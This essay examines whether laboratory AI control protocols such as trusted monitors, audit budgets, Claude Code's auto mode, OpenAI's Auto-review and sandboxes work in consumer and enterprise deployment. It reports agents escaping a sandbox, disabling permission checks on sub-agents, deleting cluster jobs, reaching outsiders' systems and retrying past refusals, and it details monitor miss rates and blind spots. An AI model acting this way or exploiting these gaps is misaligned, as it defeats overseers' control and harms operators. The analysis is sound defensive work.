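# Whether AI control protocols built for use inside a laboratory can work in mass consumer and enterprise deployment

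## What control protocols are and what they take for granted inside a laboratory

An AI control protocol is a set procedure for using an AI model that may be misaligned, so that people or software catch its harmful actions or limit the damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities "in ways that conflict with human intentions, values, or norms". Developers try to train that propensity away, and control protocols are meant to make it hard for a model to do much harm if the training has failed without anyone noticing. Researchers proposed them mainly for the companies that train the most capable models and use them in-house to write code and run experiments. Customers use many of the same models on their own systems, where it is much less clear that the protocols work.

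Claude Code, a coding agent from the developer Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a person's instructions. An Anthropic engineer uses it on the company's machines, with a model the company trained, and in most cases automated monitors review the record afterwards. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer, the healthcare technology company Garner Health, which gave the agent to all 550 of its employees and connected it to Salesforce, Zendesk and Snowflake, the outside services on which its core systems run. The engineer and a Garner employee may type the same request, but if the agent then does something destructive, the engineer has colleagues whose job is to find out why, while the Garner employee has the checks that ship with the product and whatever Garner has added.

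### One action, from proposal to execution

The *untrusted model* is the capable model in a protocol, and "untrusted" means only that nobody has established that its intentions are good. A *trusted monitor* is another model or a classifier that judges the untrusted model's actions and that the developer is willing to rely on. It is usually the weaker of the two; Anthropic, for instance, used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. The *operator* is the organisation that configures and runs an agent (the EU AI Act usually calls it the deployer). Inside a laboratory, the developer and the operator are the same company.

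Suppose an engineer asks the agent to clear failed test jobs off a shared computing cluster. The model can act on the cluster only by writing a *tool call*, a request to run a particular command. Ordinarily the scaffold would run the command immediately. Under a control protocol, the scaffold first sends it to the trusted monitor, along with the engineer's request and the agent's earlier steps. The monitor needs this context because a deletion command can look much the same whether the jobs belong to this engineer or to somebody else. The monitor then scores how suspicious the call looks. If the score is below a threshold the developer set beforehand, the scaffold runs the command and logs it.

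If the score is above the threshold, the monitor raises a *flag*. The scaffold may then *resample*, which means discarding the command and having the model write another. A model that attempts sabotage only occasionally will probably write an ordinary command the second time. If the new commands keep looking suspicious, either the task requires something risky or the model keeps attempting it anyway, and a person should look. Each review counts against the *audit budget*, the number of actions that people have time to check. The reviewer can approve the command, refuse it or shut the session down.

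The audit budget limits how high the monitor's *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless actions it flags, can be. If agents take *N* actions a week, nearly all of them harmless, and the false-positive rate is *f*, reviewers receive roughly *N* × *f* flags. If they can check only *B* actions a week, *f* can be no higher than *B*/*N*. A team that can check 50 actions in a million needs a false-positive rate of at most 0.005%, or a second filter between the monitor and the reviewers. Raising the monitor's threshold reduces the number of flags, but it also raises the *miss rate*, the share of dangerous actions that the monitor lets through.

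Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that one of the company's two internal monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic it covered. A second automated stage discarded 95% of those flags, and summarising software reduced the rest to about 30 cases a week. Across both monitors, researchers read on the order of 50 trajectories a week, each the full record of an agent's steps on a task.

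A developer measures how much such a pipeline misses by running a *control evaluation*. Testers act as a hostile model, or have a model do so, and count how many attacks get through at a given audit budget and how much harmless work the protocol delays. In one small test of this kind, Anthropic planted five transcripts from an attack exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them, though five is too few to estimate a miss rate. In real use, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by mistake. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage looks mainly for signs of more serious dangers.

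These monitors review actions after the agent has taken them, which suits harm that can be undone. OpenAI's internal monitor also worked this way when SecurityBrief New Zealand described it. In five months it covered tens of millions of coding trajectories and produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of which OpenAI's own testers had triggered on purpose. Checking actions before they run is harder because the agent has to wait. Anthropic now does this in its internal cyber evaluations, which test a model's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a classifier watches for attempts to break out of the test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is the procedure described above without the resampling step.

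### What the laboratory supplies

The developer controls the scaffold, so the scaffold can hold a command back. The developer also keeps the logs, so the monitor can see earlier steps and the developer can search past activity. After finding that its models had gained access to outsiders' computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search again found the four incidents the company already knew about. Anthropic could decide to run that search without asking anyone else. A search through customers' records would have been constrained by retention terms, privacy law and the storage of many of those records on other companies' machines.

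The developer can also instruct the users, because they are its employees. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and as their employer it needs nobody's consent to do so. It also relies on employees to monitor the model by checking its work, since they know the mistakes it tends to make, such as writing vulnerable code or overclaiming research results.

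Tasks inside a laboratory are similar, mostly software and research, so a team can learn which harmless actions keep triggering the monitor and filter them out. Use outside the laboratory lacks this regularity. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, partly to learn how people without formal coding experience fare with the tool. An unusual command may be routine for a systems engineer but a mistake by someone in accounts, and a monitor tuned only to engineers' habits has little basis for judging which it is.

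Flagged trajectories are also easier to review inside a laboratory, because the researcher who opens one works for the same company as the engineer who started it and can ask them about it. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, someone has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as practice in sorting alerts. The developer's safety staff would mostly lack the banking knowledge.

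Finally, a developer can stop its own work. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations after the incidents of summer 2026 and kept some of the riskier training environments shut for several weeks, which delayed its work. Stopping a model that thousands of companies have built into their daily business would disrupt those companies too. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot stop the model at all because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall the copies.

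Laboratories meet these conditions only in part. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity-focused reading of that document, describes an employee whose AI use was not logged and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since extended monitoring to most of the internal agent use that it had not covered. The left-hand column of the table below therefore describes what a laboratory can arrange if it makes the effort.

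| Inside the laboratory | A consumer's agent | An enterprise's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the model and runs it | The developer usually still runs it; with published weights, anyone can | The developer or a cloud company runs it, or the enterprise does so itself with published weights |
| The developer controls the scaffold | Often the developer's app, with settings the consumer can change | The enterprise's own scaffold, a supplier's, or the developer's with the enterprise's settings and connections |
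| The developer keeps complete logs | Prompts and outputs reach the developer, under privacy terms; their effects stay on the consumer's devices and accounts | Records lie with the developer, the enterprise and its software suppliers; the contract may forbid the developer to keep any |
| The developer owns the machines | A personal computer, with personal email and bank accounts within reach | The enterprise's network and the outside services it rents |
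| Users are employees under instruction | Anyone who signs up | Another company's employees, under that company's rules |
| Tasks are alike | Anything from tax returns to travel | Different in each department and each firm |
| Reviewers are the developer's own staff | The consumer, clicking "approve" | The enterprise's staff, if it appoints any |
| The developer can stop everything at once | It can suspend an account or withdraw a hosted model | It can cut off access and halt the customer's business; the enterprise can switch off only its own agents |

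The top row is the most encouraging for anyone hoping to carry a protocol over. As long as the developer runs the model, every prompt and proposed action passes through its servers, where it can check them. Anthropic already screens customers' inputs and outputs there for prohibited cyber activity such as writing malware. For detecting misalignment in customers' agents, it mentions thumbs-down reactions in the app, emailed reports and posts on social media. But users can report only what they notice, and a capable model that meant harm would presumably take care not to be noticed. Upstox reported that Anthropic, in its earlier assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, admitted that external deployments lacked monitoring aimed at sabotage. Practice is changing, and OpenAI now monitors customers' use of its GPT-6 Astra model.

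### Affordable and enforceable

To work for customers, a control measure must not take too much money, computing or human attention, or add too much delay. Someone must also be able to make sure it is applied. In a laboratory these two conditions are nearly the same, since the company that pays for a safeguard can also order its use. Among customers, a measure can meet one condition but not the other.

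Claude Code's "auto mode" is easy to decline. Instead of asking the user to approve each step, the agent submits its actions to a classifier that blocks the ones it flags as risky. If the agent keeps trying, the user eventually gets a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the effect on cost and delay may be small, and warns that some risky actions will still pass and some harmless ones will be blocked. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. That default reaches many people, but it does not bind a customer who has a reason to change it. According to Anthropic's product documentation, a settings file can turn auto mode off, and the agent then goes back to asking for approval. A separate option, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations, disables the approval prompts altogether.

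Human approval of every action has the opposite problem. A developer can enforce it by building the scaffold so that nothing runs without a click, as Claude Code long did by default, but users' attention runs short. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. That figure fits Anthropic's earlier complaint that people tire and click, but it doesn't prove that they had stopped reading, because most of the prompts probably concern routine commands, as Anthropic concedes, and the company published the figure while arguing for a replacement for these prompts. Bengio and colleagues add that people tend to trust an AI system more than it deserves, and that in chat applications with millions of users, decisions come too fast for a person to be in the loop at all.

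Even a developer can fail to apply a safeguard it has already built. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the traffic of outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The classifiers were running elsewhere, so expense hardly explains the gap. The setting that disabled them also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, which helps to explain why the gap lasted eleven months. ai.rud.is reports that a later review of the retained transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse. Anthropic controlled this traffic and could already inspect it, but it would first need the right to inspect an outside operator's traffic.

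Logging at the bank has both problems. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call is impractically expensive, and even a bank willing to pay would find the data scattered among companies that do not share it. Some customers also have contracts with *zero data retention*, a term under which the developer keeps no record of their prompts and outputs. Anthropic intends to keep 30 days of data on its most capable models, partly because it has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. ai.rud.is expects some highly regulated customers to leave because of this plan.

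## Deciding what to defend against when users and outside content are untrusted too

A monitor needs a standard to judge an action against, and inside a laboratory the obvious one is what the employee asked for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal monitor that checks everything an agent has done on a task for signs that it is bypassing a safety boundary or one of the user's restrictions. If the monitor finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI can leave that decision to the user because the user works for OpenAI and presumably wants the restriction kept.

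A customer's user may want the model to help cause harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals used Claude to help them break into other organisations' systems. Where Claude did what they asked, a monitor that only compared its actions with their requests would not have flagged anything. One attacker used a customer's stolen API key, the credential with which a company's software reaches the model, to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic says these cases are not typical misuse, but a developer that serves anyone who signs up has to plan for rare users too.

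Agents also read web pages and emails from outside the conversation, and these may contain prompt injections, which are text planted to redirect the agent. Laboratory agents read web pages too, and outside text can override the user's instructions even without an attacker. OpenAI told one agent to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the agent followed the instructions of the public project it was working on, which said to post results on GitHub. An agent that answers a company's customer email reads strangers' text all day, and some of those strangers will have a reason to plant instructions.

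### What the monitor can still use as its standard

In the table below, a trusted user is one whose requests the monitor may use as the standard for judging the agent's actions. Content is trusted if the user or the operator wrote or checked it. If the model is trusted, the monitor may also rely on the agent's explanation of what it is doing.

| User | Content | Standard if the model is trusted | Standard if the model is untrusted |
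|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Trusted | The user's request, read together with the documents and the agent's explanation | The user's request and the documents, without the agent's explanation |
| Trusted | Untrusted | The user's request; documents cannot authorise anything, and the agent's explanation may repeat planted text | The user's request, plus records the monitor can check for itself |
| Untrusted | Trusted | The developer's and operator's rules and the operator's records; the model's own refusal is a useful warning | The same rules and records, whatever the agent says about the request |
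| Untrusted | Untrusted | The same rules, and only those records that neither the user nor an outsider can alter | Those rules and records, with tight limits on what the agent can reach |

Control protocols were originally designed for a trusted user, trusted content and an untrusted model. Because the model is untrusted, the monitor can't rely on the agent's stated reasons for an action, but it can still check whether the employee using the agent wanted it. Once the user is untrusted too, that check no longer helps, and the monitor needs rules that somebody set before the session began.

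Such rules are hard to write for strangers. A security tester hired to break into a company's network needs much the same commands as an intruder, and the monitor may never have access to the contract that distinguishes them. An operator that knows its employees' jobs can write narrower rules than the developer can. Consumers are usually their own operators, so the only rules they did not choose are the developer's.

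### Whether blocking answers every cause

Anthropic's engineers sort dangerous actions by four causes. An *overeager* agent understands the task and tries to help but does more than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. An agent that makes an *honest mistake* misjudges how far the damage will spread, perhaps because it takes a shared resource for a test copy. *Prompt injection* makes the agent serve an attacker's purpose, and a *misaligned model* pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic claims that the defence is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action.

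A monitor can stop an agent from deleting a production database whatever caused the attempt, and a developer that had to diagnose each case first would act too late. But the monitor must still identify the action as one the user would not want, which is harder for some causes than for others. In Anthropic's tests of an early version of auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then treated something the user said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

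OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, in which a second agent approves or refuses requests that would otherwise go to the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent was overeager and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate for prompt injections falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data, although OpenAI thinks most of the additional actions the reviewer missed were not serious enough to refuse.

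Honest mistakes are hard to catch for a different reason, since the monitor may not have the fact that the agent got wrong. If the agent wrongly treats a folder as temporary and the request doesn't mention a folder, the conversation may contain nothing that reveals the error. Some users also have no monitor running. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux called these honest mistakes by the model and said they happened most often when people had given the agent full access without a sandbox or Auto-review.

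The claim is weakest for the misaligned model. Anthropic wrote that it did not see such models in practice, and it tuned its classifier to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, for which it had examples. OpenAI has since reported that, in cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, several of its models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks and gained access to other companies' systems. It is debatable whether those models had goals of their own or were extremely overeager, and a monitor looking at a single action could hardly distinguish the two.

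Trębacz and colleagues also claim less for their product, Auto-review, than Anthropic does for its own. They say it should not count as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage outside what the reviewer checks. Anthropic answers that a block rule catches a harmful action whatever the model's reasoning, and that a separate check on that reasoning can catch bad intent behind actions that look harmless. This answer works for actions that are plainly harmful. The closest thing to a test used synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic says that strengthening its classifier cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%, but warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

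The best response to a block also depends on why the agent attempted the action. An overeager agent will usually find a safer way to do the job once it is told the reason for the refusal. An agent following a planted instruction still has it in context and may try again, so discarding the session would be safer. If the model is misaligned, a retry gives it information about what the monitor catches, and the developer would want to investigate. Auto mode treats all three cases the same way. It returns the refusal to the agent, and hands the decision to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

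That handover is no protection if the user is the attacker. Anthropic's list does not include malicious users, which is reasonable for a product meant to protect the user from the agent, but a developer cannot extend the claim to cover them. Auto mode has soft and hard rules. By default, the soft rules cover force-pushes (overwriting a project's shared history) and the release of code to a live service. Anthropic explains that the classifier allows these actions if the user has directly and specifically asked for them. Auto-review also approves nominally risky actions that the user explicitly requests. This is correct behaviour for honest customers, who sometimes need to overwrite history, but it also lets a dishonest customer authorise a harmful action by explicitly asking for it.

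Hard rules block an action even when the user explicitly requests it. Anthropic includes a built-in rule against sending secrets or private data outside, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Both are easy for someone who controls the machine, and that person can also replace the built-in rules in a settings file. A company's administrator, however, can add deny rules that employees cannot override. Blocking can therefore stop a malicious employee if the employer has foreseen the harm and locked the rule. Against a malicious customer, the developer has to rely on the model's own refusals, screening for prohibited use and its power to close the account.

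### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox and online banking, and an employee writes, "Pay the invoices due this week." One supplier's invoice is for €18,400 and lists a new account number. The agent proposes transferring the money to that account. The supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have got into the supplier's email and altered the invoice.

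A monitor that sees only the request and the proposed transfer can confirm that the employee wanted invoices paid, but not where the account number came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation in auto mode, whose classifier does not see the material the agent has read. If the agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. On a computing cluster, a cautious monitor can block such a step and let the user clarify. In an accounts department, the same policy would block nearly every payment, because employees seldom type out account numbers.

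The company could also show the monitor the supplier's document. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that sees relevant material returned by the agent's tools. The monitor would then find the account number in the document and conclude that the agent had not invented it. But the number would also match if the invoice were forged, and any text planted to mislead the agent would now reach the monitor too.

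It helps to have a record that the sender of the document cannot edit. If the company keeps a list of suppliers' accounts and changes an entry only after phoning the supplier on a number it already had, the scaffold can refuse every transfer to an account not on the list. This check takes a few lines of ordinary software and no model. It blocks payment of the thief's invoice, and it would also stop a misaligned agent from sending the money to an account of its own choosing.

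The list does not prevent the agent's ordinary errors. An agent that pays the same invoice twice is paying the right account, so the company also needs a check against past payments. An overeager agent might pay an invoice that the company is disputing because the document lists it as due. A monitor that is itself a model is worth having here, because catching such a payment requires reading the correspondence and working out what the employee would have wanted.

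If the employee is the thief instead, she can add an accomplice to the list of suppliers and explicitly tell the agent to pay him. Her request, the list and the transfer all agree, so the monitor has no reason to flag the payment unless it looks odd beside the company's others. Accountants' usual remedy, which long predates AI agents, is to require a second person to approve any change to the list. An operator with a finance department can impose that rule, but it doesn't work against a fraudster who works alone and uses the agent to send false invoices to other people, because there is no colleague to give the second approval.

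### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The best published figures on prompt injection against these products come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. In July 2026, the testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each one ten times against the current versions of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They counted an attack as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to irreversible harm such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

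Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded with Auto-review on, and 137 of 720 (19.03%) succeeded with full access and no reviewer.

These results are better evidence about the models than about the monitors. With auto mode off and no other safeguard in place, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded on average only 0.09% of the time. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so the test gives little evidence of how well its classifier would protect a model that falls for planted text more often. The OpenAI figures are more informative because Auto-review cut a substantial success rate by about two thirds. An operator who runs a weaker or older model should expect something closer to that partial protection than to complete protection.

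The finding of zero successful attacks also has a margin of error. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios tried ten times each, so they were not independent. If they had been, the usual 95% bound would allow a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. By the same bound applied to the 72 scenarios, as many as 4% of comparable new scenarios might work at least once in ten tries. The testers had also tuned their attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the comparison faced attacks designed for a different one. A real attacker can subscribe to the product and tune attacks on the current model.

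The set-up limits the comparison between the two companies in several ways. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so it did not test the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. Codex ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a setting called "high". OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change them. Willison welcomed the figures but asked for more independent confirmation. Later in August, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) described a security researcher's report of a successful attack on auto mode.

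### Sandboxes and model-based checks

Willison's objection to auto mode predates these results and does not depend on them. When Anthropic launched it in March 2026, Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by defences against prompt injection that rely on AI, because they are non-deterministic, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. He wanted agents to run by default in a *sandbox*, where ordinary software controls which files and network addresses the agent can reach. A sandbox that blocks network access does so even if the agent has been hijacked, and no prompt can change that.

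By August, Willison accepted that auto mode, which relies on model-based checks, was better than asking people to approve action after action, at least as a guard against accidents. A check that catches most accidents prevents most of the harm they would cause, because nobody is studying the monitor and trying again. An attacker who gets past the monitor once can repeat whatever worked, so against attackers Willison would rather keep dangerous tools and data out of the agent's reach altogether.

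The main argument against relying on sandboxes alone is that people loosen them when they are too restrictive. Anthropic argues that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. OpenAI lets users decide which sites its cloud agent may visit. It says some uses are impossible without internet access, but warns that this access brings risks of prompt injection and leaked credentials. Trębacz and colleagues describe people who switched to full access, and a sizeable minority inside OpenAI who had allowed every command beginning with the name of a common programming language, which lets an agent do almost anything. If OpenAI's own staff loosen the safeguard this way, customers will probably do the same.

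A sandbox also cannot judge meaning. It can allow or block uploads to a given address, but it cannot tell whether a file is a holiday rota or the payroll. Trębacz and colleagues fairly describe the tradeoff when they say that their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". Sandbox software has its own faults, too. The OpenAI agent that posted its results on GitHub was in a sandbox meant to prevent this, but it got out after looking for a weakness for about an hour.

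Codex combines the two. The sandbox sets what the agent may do freely, and the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond it. In an illustrative count from inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The proportions vary with the task and the configuration, but the reviewer does not have to check most actions, and its mistakes cannot allow anything the sandbox forbids outright. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises customers to adjust the sandbox boundary before configuring the reviewer to approve more. The drawback is that the reviewer does not see what happens inside the sandbox, so operators should leave only things there that they can accept losing.

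For customers' agents, then, Willison seems right that the operator should first remove access the task does not need and set fixed rules, such as the list of suppliers' accounts, and then use a model to judge the actions the agent can still take. Many tasks will leave the model a lot to judge, because an agent that can never send a message or spend money is of little use to most businesses. Neither the restrictions nor the model will restrain a malicious user who administers the machine, since that person can disable the sandbox as easily as the classifier, but they cannot disable checks that run on the developer's own servers.

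## Choosing where the monitor runs

The customer cannot control a check that runs on the developer's servers, but those servers are far from the machine where the action takes effect. When the agent that pays invoices proposes a transfer of €18,400, the model writes the tool call on the developer's servers and sends it to the scaffold, which often runs on the company's own machine. The scaffold then passes the transfer to the bank. In some companies it does so through a *gateway*, a server between the agents and the services they use. A monitor can check the transfer at any of these points.

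A monitor on the developer's servers can read the employee's request, the invoice and the model's reasoning. Outsiders do not always get that reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), even Apollo Research, which tested the model before its release, had access to the reasoning on only two of its three days of testing. A monitor in the scaffold can consult local files, such as the company's list of supplier accounts. A gateway in front of the bank receives the amount and the account number, but it receives the employee's request only if the scaffold forwards it.

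| Place | What the monitor sees | Can it hold an action before it takes effect? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's scaffold | The user's requests, the tool calls and their results, and local facts such as whether a project has unsaved changes; often not the model's full reasoning | Yes, any action that the scaffold carries out | The user, unless an administrator has locked the setting; an operator that writes its own scaffold can leave the monitor out |
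| A gateway run by the operator or its cloud company | Whatever traffic the operator routes through it | Yes, if the action has to pass through it; commands on the user's own machine usually do not | The administrators of the operator or the cloud company |
| The developer's model service | The prompts, the model's reasoning, the proposed tool calls and any results the scaffold sends back | Yes, by withholding the model's output, though OpenAI's misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra does not work this way | The developer; the customer's choice of model and interface can still limit what the monitor covers |

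### Auto mode in the scaffold

In Claude Code's auto mode, the scaffold holds each risky tool call until a classifier running elsewhere returns a decision. In March 2026, that classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate probe on the server scans web pages, files and other tool results for prompt injections before the agent reads them. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context but does not stop anything.

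Anthropic explains that most calls run without reaching the classifier. An *allowlist*, a fixed list of permitted tools, covers actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files. Users can add narrow rules, for example to let the agent run a code formatter. The scaffold also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because people can inspect and undo those edits through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

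The exemption for project files relies on code review to catch subtly harmful edits. That suits a team that reviews code before releasing it, but someone who builds an app with Claude Code and can't read code may have no reviewer. Auto mode still checks some of the consequences of these edits. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what the script does.

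The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers with a single token (a word or part of a word) that either allows the call or flags it, and Anthropic instructs it to err towards blocking. Allowed calls run at once, while flagged calls go to the second stage, where the same model rereads the same material but reasons step by step before deciding. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the server can reuse almost all of the earlier processing.

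The classifier compares the call with more than twenty block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user has asked for. Operators can edit the rules and exceptions, and can list the code repositories, storage and internal services that belong to them. Until they list these, the classifier treats only the project the agent is working in as trusted. Auto mode may therefore block a new customer's agent from uploading a file to the company's own storage, because it classifies the upload as a leak.

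In March the classifier read only the user's messages and the tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's own messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. By August Anthropic had also given it some local facts, such as whether an upload's destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A monitor on the developer's servers would not have these facts unless the scaffold sent them. Adding these facts was the main improvement in the version that Apollo Research retested. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

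An agent can also hand part of its task to a helper agent. The helper receives the main agent's instruction as its user message, so everything in it looks authorised to a monitor that relies on the user's words. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the handover, while it can still compare the instruction with the real user's request. It checks again when the helper finishes, in case planted text redirected the helper, but this second check only attaches a warning to the results.

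### The March 2026 results

The miss rates of 17% and 5.7% are for the two stages combined. The 52 real overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic measured false alarms by running the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' work.

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic attempts to send data out missed (of 1,000) |
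|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the real overeager actions that the first stage caught. This tradeoff is understandable, because a product that wrongly stopped eight or nine harmless actions in every hundred would soon have few users.

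In a sample of only 52, a miss rate of 17% is about nine actions, which is compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30% (a 95% interval). The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may find harder to catch too. For the synthetic attempts, the interval is about 4% to 7%, but a large sample does not make generated attacks more like real ones. The false-positive rate may not carry over to customers either, since it describes the work of one AI company's employees.

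At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a million checked actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms, far more than the 50 that the laboratory team in the earlier example could review. Auto mode avoids this backlog by sending its refusals back to the agent.

### After a refusal

After each refusal, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. This is a form of resampling in which the model is given the reason it has to try again. After a false alarm, the agent usually finds another route and the user loses little time. If an unattended agent reaches the limit of three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the scaffold ends the process because there is no user to take over the decision.

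Chance alone would rarely trigger either limit. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three harmless calls in a row would all trigger false alarms about once in 16 million times, and a session would need about 5,000 checked calls to reach twenty. In practice false alarms cluster, because a task that needs one forbidden step often needs it again. So a session that reaches a limit probably contains something a person should look at, even if the problem is a rule that doesn't suit the customer's work.

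The arrangement also depends on the agent accepting the refusal. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review by starting models on simulated office tasks just after the reviewer had refused an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An operator whose staff can choose among models should plan for the one most likely to try to get past a refusal.

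Holding actions in the scaffold matters most when nobody can undo the damage. Inside Anthropic, an agent once tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of running software and queue deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged those commands before they ran.

Evidence from customers is harder to interpret. At Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective, but a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce the same share if each session contained about 26 checked calls, even if no action was dangerous.

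Anthropic also compared customers' sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some of the difference may arise because users keep manual approval for riskier work. One Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends manual review for such work.

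### From research preview to default

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and said Enterprise and API customers would get it within days. According to Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock*, customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could not opt in until 30 May, and from 11 July they could use it without setting a special variable.

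*PSA* (Hall, 2026) confirmed that auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Users who had already set a different default kept it. Enterprise, API and cloud customers still had to turn auto mode on themselves, but Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. On 22 October, the company announced that the default would extend to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It promised to email enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations, but gave no date for enterprise customers or the cloud platforms.

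Administrators can use a *managed settings* file, which overrides employees' own settings, to make auto mode the default for their organisation, choose a different default or disable auto mode. For organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health information, sessions start in manual mode instead of the new default, unless another setting applies.

Some of the administrator's controls depend on which provider serves the model. An enterprise can use Anthropic's admin pages to restrict its employees' choice of models, but Anthropic warns that these restrictions do not apply to sessions on the cloud platforms, where the administrator has to use managed settings. Auto mode works on every provider Anthropic supports because it comes with the scaffold.

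### Gateways and operators' own checks

An operator can also build its own check. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, wrote a *hook*, a small program that the scaffold ran before each action. The hook sent the action to a small model, which approved routine actions (about 90%) and referred anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Reviewers would still have had to check roughly one action in ten, a heavy load when agents run overnight. According to Anthropic, the engineer dropped the project when auto mode became available.

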